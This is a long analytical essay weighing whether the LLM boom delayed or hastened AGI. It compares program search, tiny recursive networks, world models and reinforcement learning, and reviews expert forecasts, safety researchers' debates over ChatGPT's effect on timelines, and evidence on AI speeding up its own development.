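If LLMs delayed AGI, at least one other approach should look as if it could have reached it sooner. The main candidates are program search, small recursive networks, world models and reinforcement learning from scratch. When the LLM boom began, some of these already had years of generous support, while others were little more than proposals.

### Program search

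Program search was ahead of LLMs on Chollet's ARC puzzles when the boom began. Johan Wind won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a program that tried chains of handwritten grid operations. It solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none.

The most striking recent result comes from AlexNot, the program search that Case and Danger combined with a neural system to reach 31.53 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By itself it scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. AlexNot looks for programs that compress a puzzle's examples. In the general form of this idea, the minimum description length principle, the learner picks the program p with the smallest value of

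L(p) + L(D|p)

L(p) is the length of the program, and L(D|p) is the length of the corrections that would turn its output into the examples D. A program that only stores the examples is long, and one that is too simple needs long corrections. AlexNot evolves its candidate programs and uses hand-designed pattern detectors to identify promising steps.

AlexNot takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. The winning system of 2025 spent $0.20, over 5,000 times as much. AlexNot's figure assumes a processor costs less than half a cent an hour, which is very cheap, but at ten times that rate AlexNot would still cost less than a five-hundredth as much as the winner.

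AlexNot's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is close to the 12.64 per cent that won third place in 2025. The comparison slightly favours AlexNot, because the 2025 entrants faced hidden puzzles and anyone can study the public ones. But ARC-AGI-2's designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, so AlexNot must be doing more than guessing quickly.

The hand-built detectors make it hard to tell how well the method would work outside ARC. A variant called AlexNot-ODE did rediscover known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements, so the method is not confined to coloured grids. But for ARC-AGI-3, Case and Danger offer only a design sketch. They say that AI should not return to purely symbolic methods, and they used Claude models to help with the code and research, so the LLM boom made this alternative easier to build.

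AlexNot is one of the best results for program search, and other attempts have done much worse. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that represents programs as long lists of numbers and combines quick guesses with step-by-step reasoning. The solver was far more efficient than brute force but scored 3.5 per cent on the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the easier version of the test.

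Chollet's company, Ndea, is working on a method he calls symbolic descent. According to Summify's summary of his March 2026 interview, the method replaces gradient descent and aims to find the shortest symbolic model of the data. Programs have no slope to follow, so the method needs another way to tell whether it is getting closer to that model. The summary does not describe one, and it mentions no test results.

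An automatic summary puts Ndea's chance of immediate success at around 10 to 15 per cent. Such summaries can easily get figures like this wrong, but this one agrees with what Chollet said when he launched the company in January 2025. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* quotes him as seeing "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough.

Odds like these are a good reason to fund Ndea, which has a team of 15 according to Y Combinator, but they don't support the claim of a long delay. Suppose this route had a one in eight chance of working, and would bring AGI eight years forward if it did. Neglecting it would delay AGI by one year on average. The case is stronger for several such routes together. If eight independent routes each had a one in eight chance, the probability that at least one would work is 66 per cent.

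### Small recursive networks

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. The model makes up for its size by using the same two-layer network many times on one problem. It holds the question x, its current answer y and a kind of scratchpad z, and repeats two operations:

1. Update the scratchpad six times, using z ← f(x, y, z).
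2. Update the answer once, using y ← f(y, z).

In training, it goes through this cycle three times before its answer is compared with the correct one. It does this up to 16 times, each time continuing from where it left off. That makes up to 336 passes through the network f, equivalent to 672 layers, with the parameters of only two.

After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, a version of the model solved 87.4 per cent of 423,000 new ones. R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none. The model also scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, above Gemini 2.5 Pro but well below Grok 4. The ARC experiments took about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost under $1,000 to rent at $2 to $3 each per hour.

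The LLMs in this comparison were general models facing unfamiliar puzzles, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each type of puzzle. The version that did best at Sudoku scored zero on mazes. For ARC, the training material included 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. The final answer was the most common one across the copies.

Later work casts doubt on how much reasoning the network does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the version ARC Prize had verified needed a label, learned in training, that identified each puzzle. It also found that voting across the altered copies added substantially to the score, and that the first round of recursion produced most of the performance. So the network looks more like a very efficient way of fitting individual puzzles than a small general reasoner.

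In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern adapted a pretrained tiny network to new puzzles within the contest's 12-hour limit. The network's 1,000 candidate answers often included the right one for more than 20 per cent of puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 difficulty, but the two answers it could submit included the right one much less often. Tiny recursive models had previously scored only in single or low double figures on ARC-AGI-2.

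CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize (2025) reports that it solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card. Like AlexNot, it looks for the shortest description of the examples, but it uses gradient descent to do so. That weakens Chollet's argument that short descriptions require a new kind of learning, although his symbolic models might still generalise better.

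The table compares these systems with NVARC, the 2025 winner, on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC combined a larger model trained on artificial puzzles with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

| System | Training material | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | The puzzle's own examples, with hand-built detectors | 13.3% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 1,280 puzzles and their altered copies | 7.8% (public puzzles) | Three days on four H100s in total |
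| CompressARC | The puzzle's own examples | About 4% | One gaming card |
| NVARC | Artificial puzzles, then the test puzzle's examples | 24.0% (hidden puzzles) | $0.20 a puzzle |

The Tiny Recursive Model is probably the best evidence in this group that researchers left a useful idea undeveloped. Most of its ingredients existed by 2020, including the transformer, networks that reuse their layers, and the ARC puzzles. Training it on that year's chips might have taken a week or two. A university group could have afforded that, so presumably either nobody tried this combination or nobody who tried it got it to work.

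The idea spread quickly. *Less is More* won the top paper prize in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes several related designs, including one that can generate several answers where the original gives only one. But the original model shows no sign yet of improving with size. Doubling the number of layers while keeping the amount of computing roughly constant lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent, probably because the larger network memorised its small training set. Jolicoeur-Martineau says nobody has a theory of why recursion works so much better than a larger network.

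### World models

LeCun's kind of world model is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including details that no one could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA predicts only a summary. If e is the network that summarises what a camera sees, x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows, training reduces the error

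‖g(e(x), a) − e(y)‖²

where g is the network that makes the prediction. The danger is that e can cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which makes prediction perfect and useless. One remedy is to calculate the target e(y) with a copy of the network that changes more slowly.

In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model it had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To choose an action, the robot's software predicts the results of various sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that did not appear in the training data, robots picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

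Sixty-two hours is a small amount of robot experience, and an LLM trained on text has nothing comparable. But the tasks were short, people had to supply pictures of the goals, and the results depended on the camera's position. Interactive world generators are also limited. Transformer reports that agents can spend only a few minutes in the scenes Google's Genie 3 produces, and can do little there beyond walking and jumping.

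LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a bolder claim for small models in a study posted on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they say a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. Even if they are right, a better representation doesn't by itself show that the small model can do more. LLM developers might also use the same kind of data without changing the type of model.

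It is unclear whether LLMs lack world models. In one experiment that Transformer describes, a small GPT-style network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. This suggests that learning to predict sequences can produce a world model. In another experiment, transformers gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but their internal map contained impossible streets, so good predictions may not guarantee a sound world model.

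World models were already doing well in games before the language model boom. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned to predict the results of its moves and matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi without using the games' rules to plan. LeCun first set out the JEPA design in full in 2022, two years after GPT-3, so the early boom cannot have deprived it of resources, and Meta then paid for its development.

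More money may help now. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If a lack of data is holding them back, world models are heading for the same kind of scaling that their supporters criticise in LLMs.

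### Reinforcement learning from scratch

AlphaZero, the best-known success of this approach, played tens of millions of practice games before it beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. That much practice is feasible only when a computer can simulate the task. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months, whereas a learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving.

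Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that turning to human data gave LLMs a breadth that AlphaZero never had, but lost the ability to discover knowledge independently. When people reward the answers that look good to them, training does little to encourage ideas whose value they would fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over years and are rewarded for measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a patient's health.

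"Welcome to the Era of Experience" only partly supports the view that researchers should have avoided LLMs. One of its main examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, whose network began as a language model. The paper also acknowledges that reinforcement learning from scratch had succeeded mainly in closed worlds with clear rules and rewards, so its argument is compatible with using LLMs to move beyond those worlds.

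Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the earlier approach had a more basic fault. Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* summarises an interview in which he called the early focus on games such as Atari's a "misstep", because the systems weren't powerful enough to represent the world. He thinks researchers had to build good representations first, and that internet text was one way to get them. He also doubts that people gain much of their intelligence through reinforcement learning, since evolution has already given them a great deal.

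The best result since the boom began may be Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system that combines reinforcement learning with a world model. In 2023 it learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Finding diamonds takes a long series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Each Dreamer agent trained on a single graphics processor. A year earlier, OpenAI had used 70,000 hours of video of people playing and 720 graphics processors to train a system that could also make a diamond pickaxe. Dreamer's developers made the task easier by making blocks quicker to break, but the difference in hardware is still large.

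But Minecraft is still a game. Silver's new company is trying to go beyond games, but it has no product yet, and Transformer doesn't expect one for quite some time.

### Neglected, or tried and overtaken?

AlexNot, the Tiny Recursive Model and Dreamer all did surprisingly well on small budgets, which suggests that the field has neglected approaches like these. If one or two people can match the third-place system of 2025 with 30 seconds of processor time, researchers have probably not explored program search very thoroughly.

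Small budgets can also make a method look better than it is, because a system that does one thing is nearly always cheaper than a system that does thousands. None of these systems can write an essay, fix a computer program or explain a contract. Goldfeder and colleagues would not count this against them, because they think generality is the wrong goal and that speed of adaptation to new tasks is a better measure. That is a reasonable view of what AI should aim for, but the delay claim is about AGI, and a system that solves one kind of puzzle very efficiently could be no closer to AGI than the chess program Stockfish is.

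The history of other approaches also seems to count against them. Symbolic AI was the leading approach from the early 1970s into the 1980s, but its expert systems lacked any knowledge that the experts could not put into words, as Transformer points out. Reinforcement learning had DeepMind's support for most of the 2010s. LLMs surpassed both approaches in breadth of ability within a few years.

An approach's failure to match LLMs in breadth is weak evidence against it if even a good approach would probably have failed with the same resources. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an approach is a faster route to AGI than LLMs. If a faster route with full support would have had a 70 per cent chance of matching LLMs in breadth by now, then a fully supported approach's failure to do so should lower the estimate to 7 per cent. If the approach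 got so little support that even a faster route would have had only a 10 per cent chance, the same failure should lower the estimate only to 18 per cent.

A lack of resources explains the failures of some approaches better than others. Early symbolic AI had researchers but very slow computers. The search that AlexNot completes in 30 seconds for a single puzzle would have taken a typical research computer of 1985 days or weeks. The failures of that period are therefore little evidence of what program search could do now, though they are evidence against writing down all of an expert's knowledge by hand.

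Underinvestment is a weaker explanation for reinforcement learning's limited results, since DeepMind gave it money, excellent researchers and about a decade. Still, nobody has trained a reinforcement learning system from scratch on the scale of a modern LLM. Training GPT-4 took roughly 300 times as much computing power as training OpenAI's Dota system. Reinforcement learning mostly lacked a wide range of tasks with reliable rewards, and a larger budget in 2018 would not have solved that problem by itself.

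The critics of LLMs also disagree about which alternative deserved the money. Chollet wants hybrid systems, but Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." The magazine also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a leading advocate of such hybrids. If funders had split the money evenly among four alternatives and only one was any good, three quarters of it would have gone to the others. A balanced boom would then have added much less work on the missing idea than the total for alternatives suggests.

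### What would show that a route was starved

If an alternative kept improving as its budget grew, and improved faster than LLMs do, that would be stronger evidence than a high score on one more benchmark. AlexNot is cheap enough to test this way. For the $0.20 a puzzle that NVARC spent, it could search about 5,700 times longer. If each tenfold increase in search time added five percentage points, its score would rise from 13 to about 32 per cent.

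There is a good chance that it would gain less. With 100 basic operations to choose from, running a blind search 5,700 times longer extends the longest program it can cover by fewer than two steps. AlexNot's search is guided, so it should do better, but its progress would depend much more on the quality of the guidance than on the amount of money spent. Someone would have to show that the guidance could improve without an LLM and without people writing new detectors for every subject.

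The system would also have to handle unfamiliar kinds of task. One that could learn ARC's grid puzzles, the games of ARC-AGI-3 and some practical work such as programming, without being redesigned, would be a serious rival to LLMs even if LLMs did each task better. It would be even stronger evidence if it learned each new task from much less experience than LLMs need, because Chollet says LLMs lack this ability.

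A successful rival to LLMs would support the delay claim only if researchers could have built it earlier. If a breakthrough in 2028 needed 2026 chips or months of programming by Claude, it would show that LLMs were not the only route to AGI, but not that they had delayed the other one. The most convincing demonstration would be to rebuild the system with hardware and software from about 2020 and find that it still works. The Tiny Recursive Model might come close to passing that test, but it has not shown the breadth of ability that AGI requires. Silver's company may eventually show that breadth, but it would be using a budget and computers that nobody working on reinforcement learning had in 2020.

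## The opposite claim that language models brought AGI closer

Some critics of OpenAI make the opposite complaint to Chollet's. They think the company started a race and drew so much money into AI that AGI will arrive years too soon. Many of them are AI safety researchers, who wanted more time to work out how to control AGI.

### Hassabis's laboratory

In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis said that AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later" if it had been developed the way he wanted. He would have preferred researchers to build it in a shared facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where they would criticise one another's ideas and make sure they understood each step before taking the next. Meanwhile, the facility would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, so that people could benefit before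 AGI arrived. According to Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, he also told the Guardian that he would have "left it in the lab for longer".

According to Hassabis, chatbots ended that plan. He said the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers handled language, which they could learn from the internet without acting in the world. Companies could then improve a valuable product just by adding engineers and money, which he said led to perhaps the fiercest competition ever.

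Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, so in his hypothetical history his laboratory would have produced it in about 2040. Chollet's figures imply that AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI, 15 to 20 years earlier than in Hassabis's history.

They disagree partly because they are imagining different scenarios. The laboratory Hassabis imagines is slow partly on purpose, since its researchers stop to test and understand what they have built. Even without chatbots, ordinary rivalry between Google and other companies would probably have moved faster than that, so the ten-year figure overstates OpenAI's effect. Hassabis also has an interest in this account, because OpenAI's chatbot overtook his company's preferred approach.

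Another remark by Hassabis suggests that the boom may have made little difference in either direction. In 2010, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis as saying of that forecast, "I think we're pretty much on track." Legg made it before AlexNet, the transformer or ChatGPT existed. But it is only one forecast, and the race may have made up for difficulties that Legg had not foreseen.

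### Safety researchers' regrets

In January 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, decided to close a Berkeley office it provided for people working on AI risk. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces his reasons. He thought people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He would have felt better about a world without any of the three companies, though he was unsure. He also suspected that talking about the dangers of AGI had mostly made people more eager to build it.

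Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AGI, has said "I did my crying in 2015". A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI safety research, thinks he meant the founding of OpenAI that year.

Habryka had a more specific argument with Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. RLHF trains models using people's judgements of their answers. Habryka thought it had turned GPT-3 into a product that people wanted. He estimated that ChatGPT, by making Google and Microsoft compete, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research.

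Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended that research and guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought ChatGPT caused a stir because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, which was three and a half months after ChatGPT.

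Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether the work on RLHF had done harm. Later in the argument, Christiano estimated that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money went more directly into AGI research than most AI spending did.

Christiano also doubted that holding back would have gained much time. If people underestimate AI for longer, they spend less on it at first, then increase spending more sharply when they realize what it can do. AI researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang.

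Christiano's argument limits Chollet's claim as much as Habryka's. If another product would have set off the same boom a few months later, ChatGPT delayed the alternatives by those few months at most, however much damage the boom did. But GPT-4 was also OpenAI's, so his reasoning suggests that ChatGPT's release mattered little and leaves open how much OpenAI mattered.

### How the same boom could do both

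Chollet and the safety researchers agree that OpenAI sped up work on LLMs, but they disagree about what AGI needs. In an example with made-up dates, the boom brings LLMs to maturity in 2028 instead of 2040, but delays the discovery of Chollet's missing idea from 2032 to 2037.

| What AGI needs | AGI without the boom | AGI with the boom | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature LLMs only | 2040 | 2028 | 12 years sooner |
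| Either LLMs or the idea | 2032 | 2028 | 4 years sooner |
| Both LLMs and the idea | 2040 | 2037 | 3 years sooner |
| The idea only | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years later |

Chollet's description of LLMs as an off-ramp belongs in the last row. If AGI needs both LLMs and the idea, the boom delays the idea by five years but still brings AGI three years earlier, because without the boom researchers would have had the idea sooner but would still have been waiting for LLMs.

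That result depends on how slowly LLMs would have developed without the boom. If they had still matured by 2030, AGI would have arrived in 2032, and the boom would have delayed it by five years. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, which makes an early date for mature LLMs more believable. But GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2026, and much of the improvement since GPT-4 has used chips bought with money from the boom.

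Chollet, who wants AGI, thinks OpenAI delayed it, while Habryka, who fears AGI, thinks OpenAI brought it closer. Each considers the change harmful, which is a reason to be a little wary of both.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers brought their AGI forecasts forward, whereas one might expect the opposite if the boom had set AGI back by years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares three surveys of researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. A separate group answered a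 similar question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey closed about four months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey took place seven months after GPT-4 did. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

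Chollet's claim has more support in the earlier period, from 2016 to 2022. Google published the transformer and OpenAI built GPT-3 in those years, yet the overall forecast hardly changed. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. The share who chose the first half rose from 10 per cent in 2016 to 18 per cent in 2022, which fits Chollet's memory of faster progress around 2015. But many more respondents chose the second half in every survey, including 60 per cent in 2023.

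None of the dates is very reliable by itself. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, but the 2023 forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The form of the question also had a large effect. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people asked for the chance in particular years implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the combined date also depends on judgement calls about which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to merge the curves. The change from 2022 to 2023 is more reliable than the dates, because the two surveys used nearly the same questions and methods.

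Newer forecasts mostly concern shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of when a model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups expected a model to manage tasks of only three to four hours by the end of 2026. These forecasts look cautious, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although their success rate may still be below 80 per cent.

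The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a similar exercise for 2025, forecasters were about right on test scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Revenue pays for more chips and experiments, so the faster-than-expected growth slightly supports the view that the boom sped up progress towards AGI.

### What a forecast leaves out

All of this is weak evidence about the delay claim, because researchers forecast when AGI will arrive, not when it would have arrived without large language models.

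Researchers' AGI forecasts can move earlier even if the boom delayed AGI. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2035 without the boom, and the boom delayed it by seven years, to 2042. Suppose also that researchers who predicted 2061 when asked in 2016 were too pessimistic. After seeing ChatGPT, they realize that some things are easier than they had thought, and they move their forecast 14 years earlier, to 2047.

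The shorter forecasts are no better as proof of acceleration, since learning that a problem is easier than it looked doesn't make anyone solve it sooner. In a more useful survey, forecasters would estimate when AGI would arrive if nobody had ever made a commercial product out of an LLM. Their answers would be guesses, but they would bear on whether LLMs changed the arrival date.

Forecasts rule out a slowdown after 2020 so severe that researchers in the field noticed it. If Chollet is right that LLMs delayed AGI, most researchers didn't notice the delay. That is possible, because they can see the progress of LLMs but not what program search would have achieved with more support.

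### Whether AGI needs another big idea

In a March 2025 survey, 76 per cent of AI experts doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Since then, LLM-based systems have gone from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2 to nearly solving it, and have proved famous conjectures.

Whether this refutes the majority depends on what "current AI approaches" means. Many of the gains came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason. Someone who counted those methods as current approaches in March 2025 should now be less doubtful, but someone who had only larger pretrained models in mind could say that developers succeeded by adding other methods.

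Some experts still doubt scaling. The Stanford-based panel of November 2026, whose 12 members include Sara Hooker, concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the best models cost too much. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. LLM developers already work on all three, so the panel's doubts about scaling do not imply that LLMs are an off-ramp. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

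Transformer reported in July 2026 that Hassabis thought existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but saw a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. He told Big Technology much the same. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI still needs continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. OpenAI also seems to be preparing for the possibility that new ideas are needed, since it has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, to study new designs.

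If a big idea is still missing after years of work on LLMs, that roughly satisfies the first two of the four conditions for a delay, which are that AGI needs the idea and that LLMs have not supplied it. In the earlier example, each condition had a 70 per cent chance, so the pair had a 49 per cent chance. Using Hassabis's estimate for the pair therefore leaves the chance of any delay at about one in four, if the other two conditions keep their made-up values.

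Needing a new idea doesn't have to mean a long wait. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. A formula with this property is

P = s/(t + s)

where t is the number of years since the last advance of a given size and P is the chance of another within s years. The transformer was nine years old, so there was an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. For an advance of that size, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years. Even people who are sure that LLMs will never become AGI should therefore, on this argument, take seriously the chance of it arriving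 around 2030.

Alexander adds that the new idea would quickly become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up to large models. They now have the computers to train a new kind of system at full size as soon as they chose. If he is right, the boom could delay the idea by two or three years and still bring AGI forward, because it removed the several years companies would otherwise have needed to scale the idea up.

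The weak point is the choice of t. If AGI needs a break as deep as the multi-layer perceptron, the type of neural network that Alexander dates to 1967, then t is 59 and the chance of such a break reaches 25 per cent after about 20 years. The formula is also not specific to AI.

Alexander also concedes to Chollet that the leading labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. He doesn't think this matters much, because if scaling stopped working, the labs would spend a few months trying out proposals that they already had "lying around". But somebody has to have produced those proposals, and Chollet complains that too few people have been doing so. If hardly anyone was looking for a successor to the transformer, the fact that none has appeared in nine years is weak evidence that one is hard to find. People might find one soon after they start looking, and might have found one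 years ago if they had started earlier.

### Whether language models could find the idea themselves

Transformer also mentions the possibility that AGI does require a new paradigm, but that LLMs could discover it instead of people. They could then make up for any delay they had caused.

Suppose the missing idea would take ten more years of work at the ordinary rate, and the boom has already delayed AGI by 2.2 years, as in one of the earlier estimates. If AI makes that work 28 per cent faster, it takes 7.8 years and the delay is made up. Making up a five-year delay would require doubling the speed. A ten-year delay could not be made up, because the remaining work would have to take no time. Only faster work on the missing idea makes up the delay, so AI that only helps companies build better LLMs would not help unless those LLMs later found the idea.

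In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But few expected AI to be doing that much of the work soon. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median estimate in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

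The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

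The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without making them faster. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report is better evidence than the opinion Kavukcuoglu gave in an interview, because it rests on measurements and a company has little reason to play down its own product.

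OpenAI's figures are more favourable to the idea of a speed-up. On 22 November it published several years of data on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

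This striking result counts against the view that pretraining was nearly exhausted, but it doesn't show why the loss fell faster. AI may have found better training methods, but OpenAI's staff may have found them too, or the company may have used much better data. Predicting code is also different from learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples, the ability on which Chollet thought pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's own *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) said that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably begin in 2027.

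For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

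A researcher who reuses existing ideas can still speed up much of AI development, because much of it involves trying known methods in new combinations. But reliance on existing ideas is close to the weakness Chollet has described since 2024, and it matters most for finding an idea that nobody has had. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the best counter-evidence, but in mathematics a proof checker can check a system's argument within minutes. An idea for a new kind of AI may look worse than existing methods until someone has trained a large system based on it, and thinking faster does little to shorten that test.
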